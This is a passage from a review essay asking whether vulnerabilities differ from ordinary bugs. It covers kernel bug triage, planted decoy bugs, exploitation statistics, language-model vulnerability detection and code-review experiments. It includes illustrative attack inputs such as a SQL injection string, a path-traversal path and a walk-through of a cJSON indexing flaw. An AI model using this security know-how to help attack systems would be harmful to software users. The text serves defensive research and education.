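The reports had some value, since an invalid read masked a more serious problem about nine times as often as the other symptoms did. But classifying an invalid read as low-risk was wrong about half the time.

The number of high-risk bugs is probably greater than 183. The researchers didn't vary the inputs for bugs that were still open, because without a patch they couldn't confirm that a new symptom came from the same bug. The tool found high-risk effects in 11% of open bugs, compared with 18% of fixed ones. It also stopped symbolic execution after four hours. When Zou and colleagues checked 83 bugs by hand, they found that the tool had missed some high-risk effects in nine of them, though it had found enough others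 to classify all nine correctly.

A high-risk bug isn't necessarily exploitable, because an attacker would still have to get past the kernel's other defences. The researchers don't claim that every high-risk bug allows this. For three bugs, they wrote demonstrations that took control of what the kernel executed. One of the three had first been reported as an invalid read. Developers had taken almost four months to fix it, and it had no CVE number, apparently because nobody had realised how serious it was.

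Labels like these seem to influence how quickly developers fix bugs. On average, they fixed out-of-bounds writes after 29 days and out-of-bounds reads after 89 days. Part of the difference may have other causes, but it is what one would expect if developers judged bugs by the first symptom.

SyzScope also suggests that the assessment needs little security-specific knowledge. Zou and colleagues did use such knowledge to define high-risk, drawing on research into exploits and on bugs that attackers had used. But the resulting list is short, and a programmer could learn it in a few minutes. The rest of the work was program analysis, working out what the code could do once a piece of memory contained the wrong values.

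The tool doesn't account for the kernel's security policy. In one of its examples, an invalid read in the code for the BFS file system turned out to allow writes to almost any address. If triggering that bug requires a malformed disk image, it is still a regular bug under the kernel's current threat model.

### Memory errors designed to be useless

The opposite mistake is to call a harmless bug exploitable. *Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) proposes inducing this mistake in attackers by filling programs with thousands of memory errors that look dangerous but aren't, so that attackers waste time on them. Because the researchers planted the bugs themselves, they knew in advance whether each one was exploitable, which is rare in studies of exploitability.

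The researchers designed the bugs in two ways. In one, the overflow reaches only a variable that the program never really uses. In the other, it overwrites something sensitive, but earlier code has removed every dangerous value, so the worst result is a crash. To disguise the bugs, the researchers spread the code that removes dangerous values across several places and passed the useless variable from function to function as if it mattered.

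They then ran a popular triage tool, which estimates from a crash whether the bug behind it is exploitable, on 2,864 bugs of the second design in a web server, an audio library and a program that identifies file types. None of these bugs was exploitable, but the tool rated 1,904 of them "exploitable" and the other 960 "probably exploitable".

That result is weaker evidence against the triage tool than it seems, because such tools are designed to overestimate danger so that nobody overlooks a serious bug. The test also included no exploitable bugs, so it doesn't show whether the tool can distinguish them from non-exploitable ones. Hu and colleagues didn't test human attackers either, and they acknowledge that their bugs contain artificial patterns that would make them recognizable.

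Still, the triage tool's classification, like the syzbot labels, was based on what happened at the point of failure in a single run. The tool detected that the program had corrupted sensitive memory, but not that earlier code had removed every value useful to an attacker. A better tool could discover this by following the path to the crash, but that wouldn't be enough to dismiss the bug, because another path might reach the same faulty line with fewer restrictions. The tool would have to examine every path to that line.

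Even researchers who set out to make harmless bugs had trouble being sure they had succeeded. They left out overflows into an unused variable on the heap, the area from which a program requests blocks of memory as it runs, because they couldn't guarantee that the overflow would always hit that variable. What sits next to a heap block depends on everything the program has requested and released so far. For the heap bugs they kept, they worked through the code of one memory allocator case by case, and they acknowledged that they might have missed a case that allows exploitation. They also warned that later changes to a program could make a harmless bug exploitable, so they intended the bugs for finished, compiled programs rather than for source code that developers keep editing.

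Whether a bug counts as "unexploitable" depends on a policy here too. Many of the planted bugs crash the program, so Hu and colleagues restricted the idea to software where a crash caused by malicious input doesn't affect anyone else, such as a web server that immediately replaces a crashed process.

### Exploitable and exploited

Attackers use only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. That is equal to about 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same six months.

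This percentage is a ratio between two different groups, because many newly exploited vulnerabilities are old. VulnCheck added 884 vulnerabilities to its list in 2025, and only 47.7% of them had 2025 CVE numbers (VulnCheck, 2026). That makes about 422, the number that CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports. Counting all 884 would roughly double the percentage.

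VulnCheck tracked exploit code for 10,480 of the 2025 CVEs, about 25 times as many as attackers are known to have exploited. But AI systems generated much of the additional code, and some of it was misleading or didn't work. Published exploit code therefore may not show that a flaw is exploitable until someone has tested it.

A vulnerability can be exploitable and still not be counted in the 1.4%. Attackers want software that many organisations use and that they can reach over the internet. A third of the vulnerabilities newly listed in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, which run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Attackers may never target an equally exploitable flaw in an obscure program. Other flaws are not counted because users install the fix in time, or because nobody notices the attacks. Counts of exploited vulnerabilities also differ. Greig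 (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 127 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in 2025, less than a third of VulnCheck's 422.

The number of published CVEs is also a poor measure of how many flaws are exploitable. The Linux kernel team assigns a CVE number to any fix with possible security consequences, so its entries must include many bugs that nobody could exploit. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both published CVEs and attacks, deliberately does not calculate a ratio between them, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of CVEs but not the number of attacks.

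Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025, while the share VulnCheck lists as exploited stayed at about 1.4%. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published vulnerabilities rose 105% from the year before, while additions to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%. These figures don't establish that most of the new entries are harmless, because many of the newest have had little time to be attacked. Garrity warns that exploitation often begins months or years after publication, and in the first half of 2026 the median delay before a vulnerability joined VulnCheck's list was 80 days.

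An attack proves that a flaw is exploitable, but a flaw with no known attacks may still be exploitable. For example, Syzbot reported CVE-2019-2215, a use-after-free bug in Linux, and the kernel's developers fixed it within 52 days as an ordinary bug. According to Zou and colleagues, the fix then took more than a year to reach Android phones because nobody had recognised that the bug could give an attacker full control of them. Google obtained a CVE number only after discovering that attackers were already exploiting the bug.

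## Do vulnerabilities look different from other bugs in the code?

The developers who fixed CVE-2019-2215 saw the faulty code but treated it as an ordinary bug. If vulnerabilities looked recognisably different from other bugs, a tool could have warned them without any information about attackers. Researchers have been searching for such a difference for well over a decade. They first compared files, then fixes, and now mostly study language models.

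### Buggy files and vulnerable files

In *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?* (2010), an early study of the Firefox browser, Shin and Williams tested whether a model that predicts ordinary bugs also predicts vulnerabilities. About 20% of Firefox's files had a known bug and 3% had a known vulnerability. For each file, they measured how long and complex it was, how much programmers had changed it, and how many bugs it had in the previous release. They trained one statistical model to predict which files had bugs and another to predict which had vulnerabilities.

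Both models found over 90% of the vulnerable files (their recall), but only 9% of the files they flagged were vulnerable (their precision). Picking files at random would have given a precision of about 3%. A revised analysis in 2013 again found almost no difference between the two models. Both could reach 83% recall, with 11% precision for the bug model and 12% for the vulnerability model.

The bug model was therefore a good substitute for the specialised one, but this is weak evidence that vulnerabilities resemble other bugs. Both models used measurements of a file's size and activity, not the code itself, so neither could have detected a feature found only in vulnerable code.

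In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (2015), Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan examined 703 vulnerabilities and 374,686 bug-tracker entries, some of them feature requests, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. For each of five releases, they counted the bugs linked to each file in the year before and checked whether developers fixed a vulnerability in that file in the year after.

Files that turned out to be vulnerable had more earlier bugs than the rest. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gap was 0.74 for the first release and between 0.29 and 0.57 for the other four. Even at 0.74, the distributions of earlier bug counts for the two groups of files overlapped by 71%. A history of crashes and other stability problems was little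 help in predicting vulnerabilities, while a history of security bugs was usually more useful. The 20 files with the most vulnerabilities per line and the 20 with the most bugs per line had no files in common in any of the five releases.

Camilo and colleagues conclude that bugs and vulnerabilities are "empirically dissimilar groups", but their data support only the narrower claim that the two tend to turn up in different files. The mistakes could still be identical. For example, the same missing length check would be a vulnerability in a file that decodes images from strangers but an ordinary bug in a file that draws menus. Security researchers probably also spend more time on the image decoder, so they would find more of its vulnerabilities.

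Fixes for security bugs were much like fixes for functional bugs in OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. In *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects*, Ah-kiow and Tan (2024) read 170 OpenTitan bug reports, judged each against the project's threat model, and classed 52.9% as security bugs. Security fixes changed 2.7 files on average and functional fixes changed 3.1. Both kinds added or removed the same sorts of statement in similar proportions.

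The clearest differences were in how people handled the bugs. Security bugs took more discussion, averaging 6.5 messages against 4.7, and developers closed them sooner, after 21 days instead of 36. The study covers only one project, written in a language for describing circuits, and almost any mistake in a security chip might matter. Counting types of statement is also a crude way to compare fixes, since it would miss a change from one variable to another. Still, the study is one of the few direct comparisons of security bugs with other bugs, and it showed no difference in the code.

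### Recognising a fix that nobody announced

Software makers sometimes fix a vulnerability without telling anyone that it was one. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) describes a fix released this way in May 2023, which most users didn't install promptly because of the silent release. A tool that could recognise such fixes from the changed lines would be useful to both defenders and attackers. It would also show that the code itself contains information that helps distinguish vulnerability fixes from other changes.

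Programmers submit changes as commits, each containing the changed lines and a message that describes them. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) merged 20 collections totaling more than 180,000 commits and trained 270 models to separate vulnerability fixes from other commits. They gave some models the whole commit, some only the message and some only the code.

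They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives the scores for CodeBERT, a small language model for code, and for a simple method that weighs the words that appear and ignores their order. "New projects" means the test contained no commits from projects used in training.

| What the classifier received | CodeBERT, familiar projects | CodeBERT, new projects | Word counting, new projects |
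|---|---|---|---|
| Message and code | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Message only | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Code only | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Removing the code barely changed the score, but removing the message lowered it by about a quarter. About 32% of the commits in this collection were vulnerability fixes, so a program that labeled every commit a vulnerability fix would have a precision of 0.32, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.48. When CodeBERT used the code on new projects (the last row), its F1 was only 0.05 higher than that.

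Some of the success with messages is circular, because the vulnerability fixes in several of the original collections were found by searching messages for telltale words. Developers deliberately leave those words out of the messages for silent fixes. Messages from security fixes also became less informative between 1999 and 2025, according to *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (2026), which examined 50,673 of them.

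Larger models did better on code alone. The largest that Loose and colleagues trained, with 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored about 0.7 when all the vulnerability fixes in the test had CVE numbers. But most commits in a real project have nothing to do with security, so a useful tool must raise very few false alarms. When the researchers allowed false alarms on at most 0.5% of the other commits, every model they had trained on code alone missed at least 80% of the vulnerability fixes. If a project had 100 vulnerability fixes among 10,000 commits, such a model would catch at most 20 of them and raise up to about 50 false alarms.

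The researchers then read 200 of the largest model's mistakes. Among the CVE fixes it had missed, 54% contained no decisive sign in the changed lines. CVE-2021-44758, a flaw in the login software Heimdal, shows how this can happen. The fix corrects a check in one function, but the crash it prevents, a read through a null pointer, happens in another function that the commit doesn't change.

Some of the false alarms were labelling mistakes in the data. Most of the others were changes that did contain a familiar security pattern, often a fix for a bug found by a fuzzer, but experts judged the bugs impossible to exploit. So the model had learned roughly what a vulnerability fix looks like, but many ordinary fixes look the same.

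The researchers tried two ways of supplying more code, and neither reliably improved the results under the strict limit on false alarms. One added the statements that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the other used a system that includes connections between functions across the project. When the experts checked labels by hand, they spent most of their time finding out how the surrounding system worked and what an attacker could do to it.

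Newer models are hard to test this way. When Loose and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.7, which had no web access, the changed lines, it repeatedly replied with the right CVE number or commit identifier. It had evidently memorised those cases, so its answers can't show whether the code alone would have been enough.

### Scores inside a language model

A model may have learned more than its answers show. As a language model processes a function, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. In probing, researchers train a very simple classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from these numbers, without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts the property well, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract. A failed probe is harder to interpret,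 because the information may be missing or may be stored in a more complicated form.

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, probed eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using C code from real vulnerabilities and the fixed versions of that code. They report most results as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two vulnerable functions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the vulnerable function scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

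Probes distinguished types of weakness well, with a median AUROC of 0.877, but distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code poorly, with an AUROC of 0.648 at best. Removing the influence of code length left the peak AUROC for vulnerable versus fixed code between 0.64 and 0.66 in all eight models, so length didn't explain the poor result.

The first number is less impressive than it sounds because every example in that test was vulnerable. The probe only had to tell one kind of vulnerability from another, such as a path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) from a buffer overflow. Code that builds file names differs from code that copies bytes even when neither contains a mistake. For closely related memory errors, where the code does similar things, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.72.

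The researchers got a much better result when they compared the two versions of the same function. Let vᵢ be the activations for the vulnerable version of function i and sᵢ those for the fixed version. They averaged each group over the training examples and took the direction from one average to the other:

d = (mean of v − mean of s) / length of (mean of v − mean of s)

In 87–88% of new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction, meaning that (vᵢ − sᵢ) · d > 0. Guessing would give 50%.

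Three invented pairs of scores show how a model can be so good at ranking and so poor at classifying:

| Function | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Login check | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| File reader | 8.4 | 8.3 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in every pair, so the ranking within pairs is perfect. But the vulnerable image decoder scores far below the fixed login check, and AUROC across all nine comparisons of a vulnerable version with a fixed one is only 0.67. The score depends mostly on what the function does, and the mistake shifts it slightly. Someone who has only one version, with a score of 5.2, can't tell whether it is vulnerable.

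Melo and colleagues interpret the direction as a measure of relative risk. It transfers fairly well between types of flaw. A direction learned from buffer overflows ranked 83.9% of information leaks and 80.0% of resource leaks correctly. But every pair also consists of an older version of the code and its revision. The direction might partly measure whether code has been revised, perhaps because revised code contains more checks, and this would transfer between types of flaw just as well. To rule that out, the researchers would need similar pairs from changes unrelated to security, but they found almost none. One collection of C++ refactorings had 16 examples.

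Testing the direction on pairs from ordinary bug fixes would be even more informative. If it also ranked code with a wrong chart colour above the corrected version, it would be measuring mistakes in general. Nobody knows whether much larger models organise this information in the same way, either.

### Training on the wrong contrast

Another option is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on labelled examples of the task. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,747 vulnerable functions. The safe examples were 19,418 unrelated functions in one version of the experiment and 19,418 repaired copies of the vulnerable functions in the other.

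Models trained and tested on unrelated functions reached F1 scores of 78–84%, while those trained and tested on repaired functions reached 59–68%. About 56% of the examples were vulnerable, so labeling everything vulnerable would give an F1 of about 72%, higher than any model trained on repaired functions reached. Those models' accuracy was 56–58%.

The researchers then took the models trained on unrelated functions and tested them on the repaired functions. The models classified 94–95% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. They had learned to recognise the kind of function that tends to have vulnerabilities, and a repaired function is still of that kind. Huang and colleagues call this the "semantic trap".

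They also trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, using explanations from a stronger model that had been told the right answer. This made the models less sensitive to irrelevant changes such as renamed variables or extra spaces. It also reduced false alarms, but mostly by making the models more reluctant to call any code vulnerable. After this training on unrelated functions, Llama 3.1 flagged 69% of vulnerable functions and 65% of repaired ones.

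Simple statistics can do about as well as many of these models. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an evaluation by Weissberg and colleagues, a classifier matched state-of-the-art language models using only classic code metrics. These are measurements such as length and the number of branches, much like the ones Shin and Williams used for Firefox. According to Huang and colleagues, Weissberg and colleagues concluded that the language models' predictions rely heavily on surface features equivalent to such metrics. Code metrics are useful for guessing where vulnerabilities will be, but they are almost no help in telling whether a particular check is missing.

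De Wachter and colleagues, who work for a security firm, found the same pattern in a model with about 4 billion parameters that outputs only a score. Its AUROC was 0.73 when it compared vulnerable functions with unrelated ones, but 0.56 when it compared them with their repaired versions. Six other small models scored between 0.50 and 0.62 on the comparison with repaired versions.

One of their examples, CVE-2025-57052, comes from cJSON, a library that reads data in the JSON format. A function in it converts text into a position in a list, one character at a time, and should stop at the first character that isn't a digit. This is the faulty condition, slightly simplified:

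```
while (text[i] >= '0' && text[0] <= '9')
```

The second half tests the first character, `text[0]`, when it should test the current one, `text[i]`. Computers store characters as numbers, with `0` as 48 and `a` as 97. For the text `1a`, the function reads the 1, then the `a`, and calculates 10 × 1 + (97 − 48) = 59. A program looking up item `1a` in a short list should get an error, but it might instead read memory well past the end of the list. The fix changed one index. The model scored the vulnerable version 0.307 and the fixed version 0.294.

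A careful programmer can find this mistake without knowing anything about security, since `1a` isn't a number and 59 is wrong. To see why it is a vulnerability, the programmer also needs to know two things that aren't in the function: strangers may choose the text, and the code that uses the result may not check it.

Across 71 such pairs, the vulnerable version scored higher in only 30, with 16 ties. That is much worse than the 87–88% that Melo and colleagues got from activations. The two teams used different models and data, but one plausible explanation is that a model's activations register a small change that barely affects its answer. (De Wachter and colleagues still found the scores useful for deciding which functions to examine first, though on known CVEs the ranking beat random order by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4.)

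### When one function can't settle the question

Most collections of vulnerable code consist of single functions, and often a single function doesn't contain the answer. Suppose the 16-byte routine is a function of its own:

```
void save_name(char *text, int length) {
    char buffer[16];
    copy_bytes(buffer, text, length);
}
```

The buffer can't overflow if every function that calls `save_name` first rejects lengths above 16, but an attacker may be able to overflow it if even one caller omits that check. The text of `save_name` is the same in both programs, so no classifier that receives only these lines can classify both correctly.

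The way researchers build collections makes this worse. They usually take a commit that fixed a vulnerability and label the functions it changed as vulnerable. If the programmer repairs `save_name` by adding the missing check to its caller, the caller gets the label even though it contains no buffer, and `save_name`, where the overflow happens, gets no label. Loose and colleagues also point out the opposite problem. A commit may repair a real memory bug in a function whose input no attacker can control. The function is a fair example of a memory error, but the commit didn't fix a vulnerability.

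A model may therefore score poorly on such data either because it failed to understand the code or because the example left out information that anyone would need. AI systems that search for vulnerabilities in real projects usually have an advantage because they can read other files and run the program.

*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) shows how much the missing information can help. It describes a tool that follows data through a Python web application, starting where a request arrives. At each step, a language model updates a short description of what each variable contains, such as "file path from user". The tool then compares these descriptions with written rules, such as one that a function that opens files must not receive a path from a user unless the program has checked it first. Without that check, a visitor might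 send `../../etc/passwd` and receive a file from outside the intended folder.

On known vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, the tool was right 88% of the time. It did about as well on vulnerabilities reported after the language model's training ended, so memorised answers probably don't explain the result. It also found 15 potential new vulnerabilities in 103 popular projects, and developers have confirmed nine of them.

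These results aren't directly comparable with the studies of C code, because the tool looks for a few well-known kinds of mistake in web applications, where the boundary between the program and untrusted users is easy to find. But they do suggest that an analysis can tell a vulnerable program from its repaired version if it covers the path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation and somebody has stated what must not happen there. The tool did use security knowledge, since its rules came from descriptions in the CWE list. The language model then worked out what ordinary variables and functions were for. For instance, it could recognise a function named `allowed_file` as a safety check, while CodeQL, a widely used code analysis tool with nearly 500 handwritten rules, did not.

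### The comparison that is mostly missing

Nearly all the experiments on language models compare vulnerable code with unrelated code or with its own repaired version. A model can do well on the first comparison by recognising risky subjects such as image decoding, but the second requires it to detect a mistake. Because the data contain no separate group of ordinary bugs, a model that could find every bug could get a perfect score on both comparisons without distinguishing vulnerabilities from other bugs.

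The silent-fix experiments come closer to comparing vulnerabilities with ordinary bugs, because their "other commits" include ordinary bug fixes. But those commits also include new features and routine tidying, which should be easier to rule out. The scores were low even with these easier cases, and would probably be lower in a test against ordinary bug fixes alone.

Suitable examples for such a test already exist, mislabelled as vulnerability fixes. Loose and colleagues had two security experts check a sample of 200 commits, with a third to settle disagreements. Where a supposed vulnerability fix had a CVE number, the label was right 91% of the time. Where it had none, the experts found a security-relevant pattern in 66.7% of cases, but a flaw that an attacker could reasonably exploit in only 28.8%. So about 38% of the fixes without a CVE number repaired something that looked like a vulnerability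 but, as far as the experts could tell, wasn't one. One labelled fix in these collections, from the web cache Varnish, corrects a call that cleared too little memory. The old call was a bug, but it was harmless because the program always cleared that memory again before using it.

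## Can good programmers without security training spot vulnerabilities?

In experiments, good programmers who have never studied security often find vulnerabilities less readily than other bugs. This may mean that coding skill isn't enough to recognise vulnerabilities, but a reviewer can miss one for three different reasons.

The website that pasted a visitor's name into a database command, so that `John' --` got past the password check, had a flaw that security specialists call SQL injection, after the language of the command. Reviewers might miss it for different reasons. One might lack the programming skill to see that the name becomes part of the command. Another might see this but, through inattention, consider only honest visitors with ordinary names. A third might consider dishonest visitors but not know that a quotation mark can end the name and turn what follows into instructions.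 Only the third would gain much from reading about attacks, and a thorough understanding of SQL might help just as much.

### Experience is a poor guide

In a 2013 study, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser) and cross-site request forgery (a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend). Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective.

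These developers knew they were looking for security problems, so they can't simply have forgotten about attackers. But the result doesn't show whether they misread the code or didn't know the attacks. Experience didn't help much in Chromium OS either. Reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a vulnerability, though that may only be because projects give their hardest changes to their most experienced reviewers.

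### A famous flaw and an obscure one

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that came closer to separating the three causes. They asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations, without mentioning security. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience.

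Eighty reviewers received a version open to SQL injection. The other 66 received a version that accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a negative number gave the user an unintended benefit. In a vacation system, for example, a request for −5 days might raise an employee's balance from 10 days to 15. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case.

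After the review, the researchers gave everyone a definition of a vulnerability and asked about their security knowledge. They then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let anyone who had missed it look again.

| Result | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked number (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the ordinary bug | 39 (49%) | 37 (56%) |
| Found the vulnerability in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
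| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The ordinary bug served as a check on whether people had read the code properly. Reviewers who found it were not measurably more likely to find the vulnerability, so careless or incompetent reading probably doesn't explain most of the misses. (With groups this small, the test could have overlooked a modest link.)

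The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection. Many of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Some of the improvement might come from reading the code twice, since no group took a second look without a warning. But nobody reported the ordinary bug for the first time on the second look, which suggests that the warning redirected people's attention and didn't just give them more time.

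It helped only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Both flaws come from unchecked input, and similar checks would fix them. But SQL injection appears in textbooks, in lists of common vulnerabilities and even in a well-known web comic, and reviewers who found it often said it was common and easy to notice. Failing to check for a negative number is not as well known, so reviewers had to work out for themselves what a dishonest employee might type.

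This result doesn't fully support either side of the argument about whether security knowledge is necessary. Recognising a famous attack clearly helped, but programmers can ask what happens when a number is negative without knowing any named attack, and they ask that kind of question when looking for ordinary bugs. The 45 people who never found this flaw blamed a lack of attention or a focus on other parts of the code more often than a lack of knowledge. These explanations are not very reliable, because someone who doesn't know what to look for may think they just weren't paying attention.

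Eight people explained that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. They evidently saw that the program was wrong, but misjudged which mistake a user could exploit.

### What one instruction can do

The second experiment tested a weaker hint on separate groups. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code contained two vulnerabilities. When a database command failed, the program copied the whole command into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now defeat quickly.

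One group received no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Some also had to work through a checklist of either 22 questions or seven questions that all applied to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
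| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A short instruction cannot have taught anyone how log files leak passwords, so most of the people it helped must already have been able to find the flaw but had not been looking for it. Among those who did not get the instruction, the only person who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake.

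Reviewers without the instruction found 12% of the vulnerabilities, while those given only the instruction found 54%. Braz and colleagues describe this as making detection eight times more likely, but that figure compares odds rather than percentages.

Of the people given the instruction, 54% were still unaware of the logged password and 39% were still unaware of the MD5 problem. People who missed the password usually said they had overlooked it. For MD5, they mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, which is plausible because a reviewer can't learn from the code that MD5 is weak and has to know it already.

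The checklists included questions relevant to both flaws but made no significant difference. Asking whether a program uses a strong method does little to help someone who thinks MD5 is strong, and one reviewer with a checklist had judged it a good choice. Other reviewers read the checklist only after finishing their review, or ignored it.

Neither experiment included code without a vulnerability, so the instruction may have made people better at recognising vulnerabilities, or just more willing to call something a vulnerability. The 2013 study gives some reason to suspect the second explanation, because developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

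Reviewers in real projects don't usually get such an instruction. *SeRe* (2026) cites a finding by di Biase and colleagues that only 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned security. It also cites work by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers often noticed race conditions (bugs that depend on which of two operations finishes first) and failures to release memory or files, but often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The problems they often noticed also make programs unreliable for honest users, so a reviewer can find them without thinking about an attacker.

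### Passwords in plain text

Programmers also forget about security when they write code. For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a working day to add user registration to a social network. The researchers told ten of the students to store the passwords securely. The other ten believed the study was about how easy two programming frameworks were to use.

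A secure program stores a hash of the password, a scrambled value that is hard to reverse, instead of the password itself. Before hashing, it adds random data called a salt, so that two users with the same password get different hashes. None of the ten students without the instruction hashed or salted the passwords. Of the ten with it, seven hashed the passwords, and four met the researchers' standard for a secure solution.

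In interviews afterward, nine of the ten students who hadn't protected the passwords showed at least a basic understanding of hashing, and six could also explain what a salt was for. In an earlier trial run, some students finished the task, read survey questions about password security, and went back to fix their code. They had the knowledge and skill but hadn't thought the task called for them. Several participants in the main study said they hadn't been asked for security, and some expected that in a company a supervisor or security expert would ask for it.

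Some students who received the instruction still produced insecure solutions. One who could explain both hashing and salting used MD5 without a salt and believed the result was secure. Three of the four secure solutions, including one by a student who couldn't explain either concept correctly, used a ready-made component from the framework. Knowing what to ask for can therefore be enough when someone else has already built the specialised knowledge into a tool.

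These were small groups from one university, and Naiakshina and colleagues don't claim the percentages apply to developers in general. Some of the students also said they would have been more careful with real users' data. But according to *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), professional freelancers also ignored security in password storage unless someone prompted them, and they had an even wider range of misconceptions than the students.

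### What hackers have that testers lack

Software testers routinely look for faults, so they are useful to compare with hackers, who look specifically for vulnerabilities. Votipka reported on interviews with 25 testers and hackers about how they search for vulnerabilities and how they learned to do it. The two groups described similar processes but got different results, mostly because the breadth of their experience differed.

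The interviews suggest that hackers have seen more than ordinary programmers, not that they read code by a special method that programmers lack. They may have seen more kinds of attack, or they may have seen more kinds of program and more ways for programs to fail, which would be ordinary technical experience. People's accounts of their own work can't settle which matters more. Interviews are also a poor way to find out whether people forget about security at work, because the questions remind them of it.

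Some security tasks seem to need knowledge that programming alone doesn't provide. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020), developers who entered a secure-coding contest struggled to understand and implement complex security concepts, even though the contest's focus on security gave them good reason to think about attackers.

### Later studies and failed reminders

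Few researchers have repeated experiments like these. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (Mack, Berens and colleagues, 2026) searched 13 venues and found only 24 replications of user studies from 2016 to 2025, none of them exact. Experiments with students, freelancers and code reviewers support the broad finding that prompts help, but each exact percentage comes from a single experiment.

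More recent work also shows that not every reminder helps. In *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, researchers encouraged 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in terms of one of three social identities before reviewing code. This had no significant effect on the reviews, though it was a much less direct prompt than a request to look for vulnerabilities. The developers paid attention to security only intermittently, and they noticed different things.

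Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched them complete security-relevant tasks with an AI coding assistant. None of those who did the coding task included a security requirement in their first request to the assistant, even if they had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. Whether they had learned software development before or after such assistants appeared made no reliable difference.

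These developers had the relevant knowledge, and the conversation had brought it to mind minutes earlier, but they still treated the task as a request for working code. Bappy and colleagues argue that the assistants encourage this by presenting code generation as a matter of making code work, so security comes up only when someone reviews the result. Telling developers that security is part of the job seems to help more than reminding them that attackers exist.

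### From programmers to language models

Failing to think about security is a serious problem for a company with hundreds of developers, but it matters much less for judging what a language model can do, because anyone can easily add a request to look for vulnerabilities to the model's prompt. Models do sometimes fail to look for vulnerabilities they can recognise. Those tested in *Broken by Default* (2026) recognised 70 of 89 vulnerable programs that they had written themselves once the researchers asked for a security review.

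A prompted model is therefore better compared with people who already knew to look for vulnerabilities. Even they missed a great deal, but some of their misses reflect limited patience. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who spent longer on the code were more likely to find the password in the log, and interruptions made them less likely to find it. A model can examine every input and log message in turn, as many times as its user will pay for.

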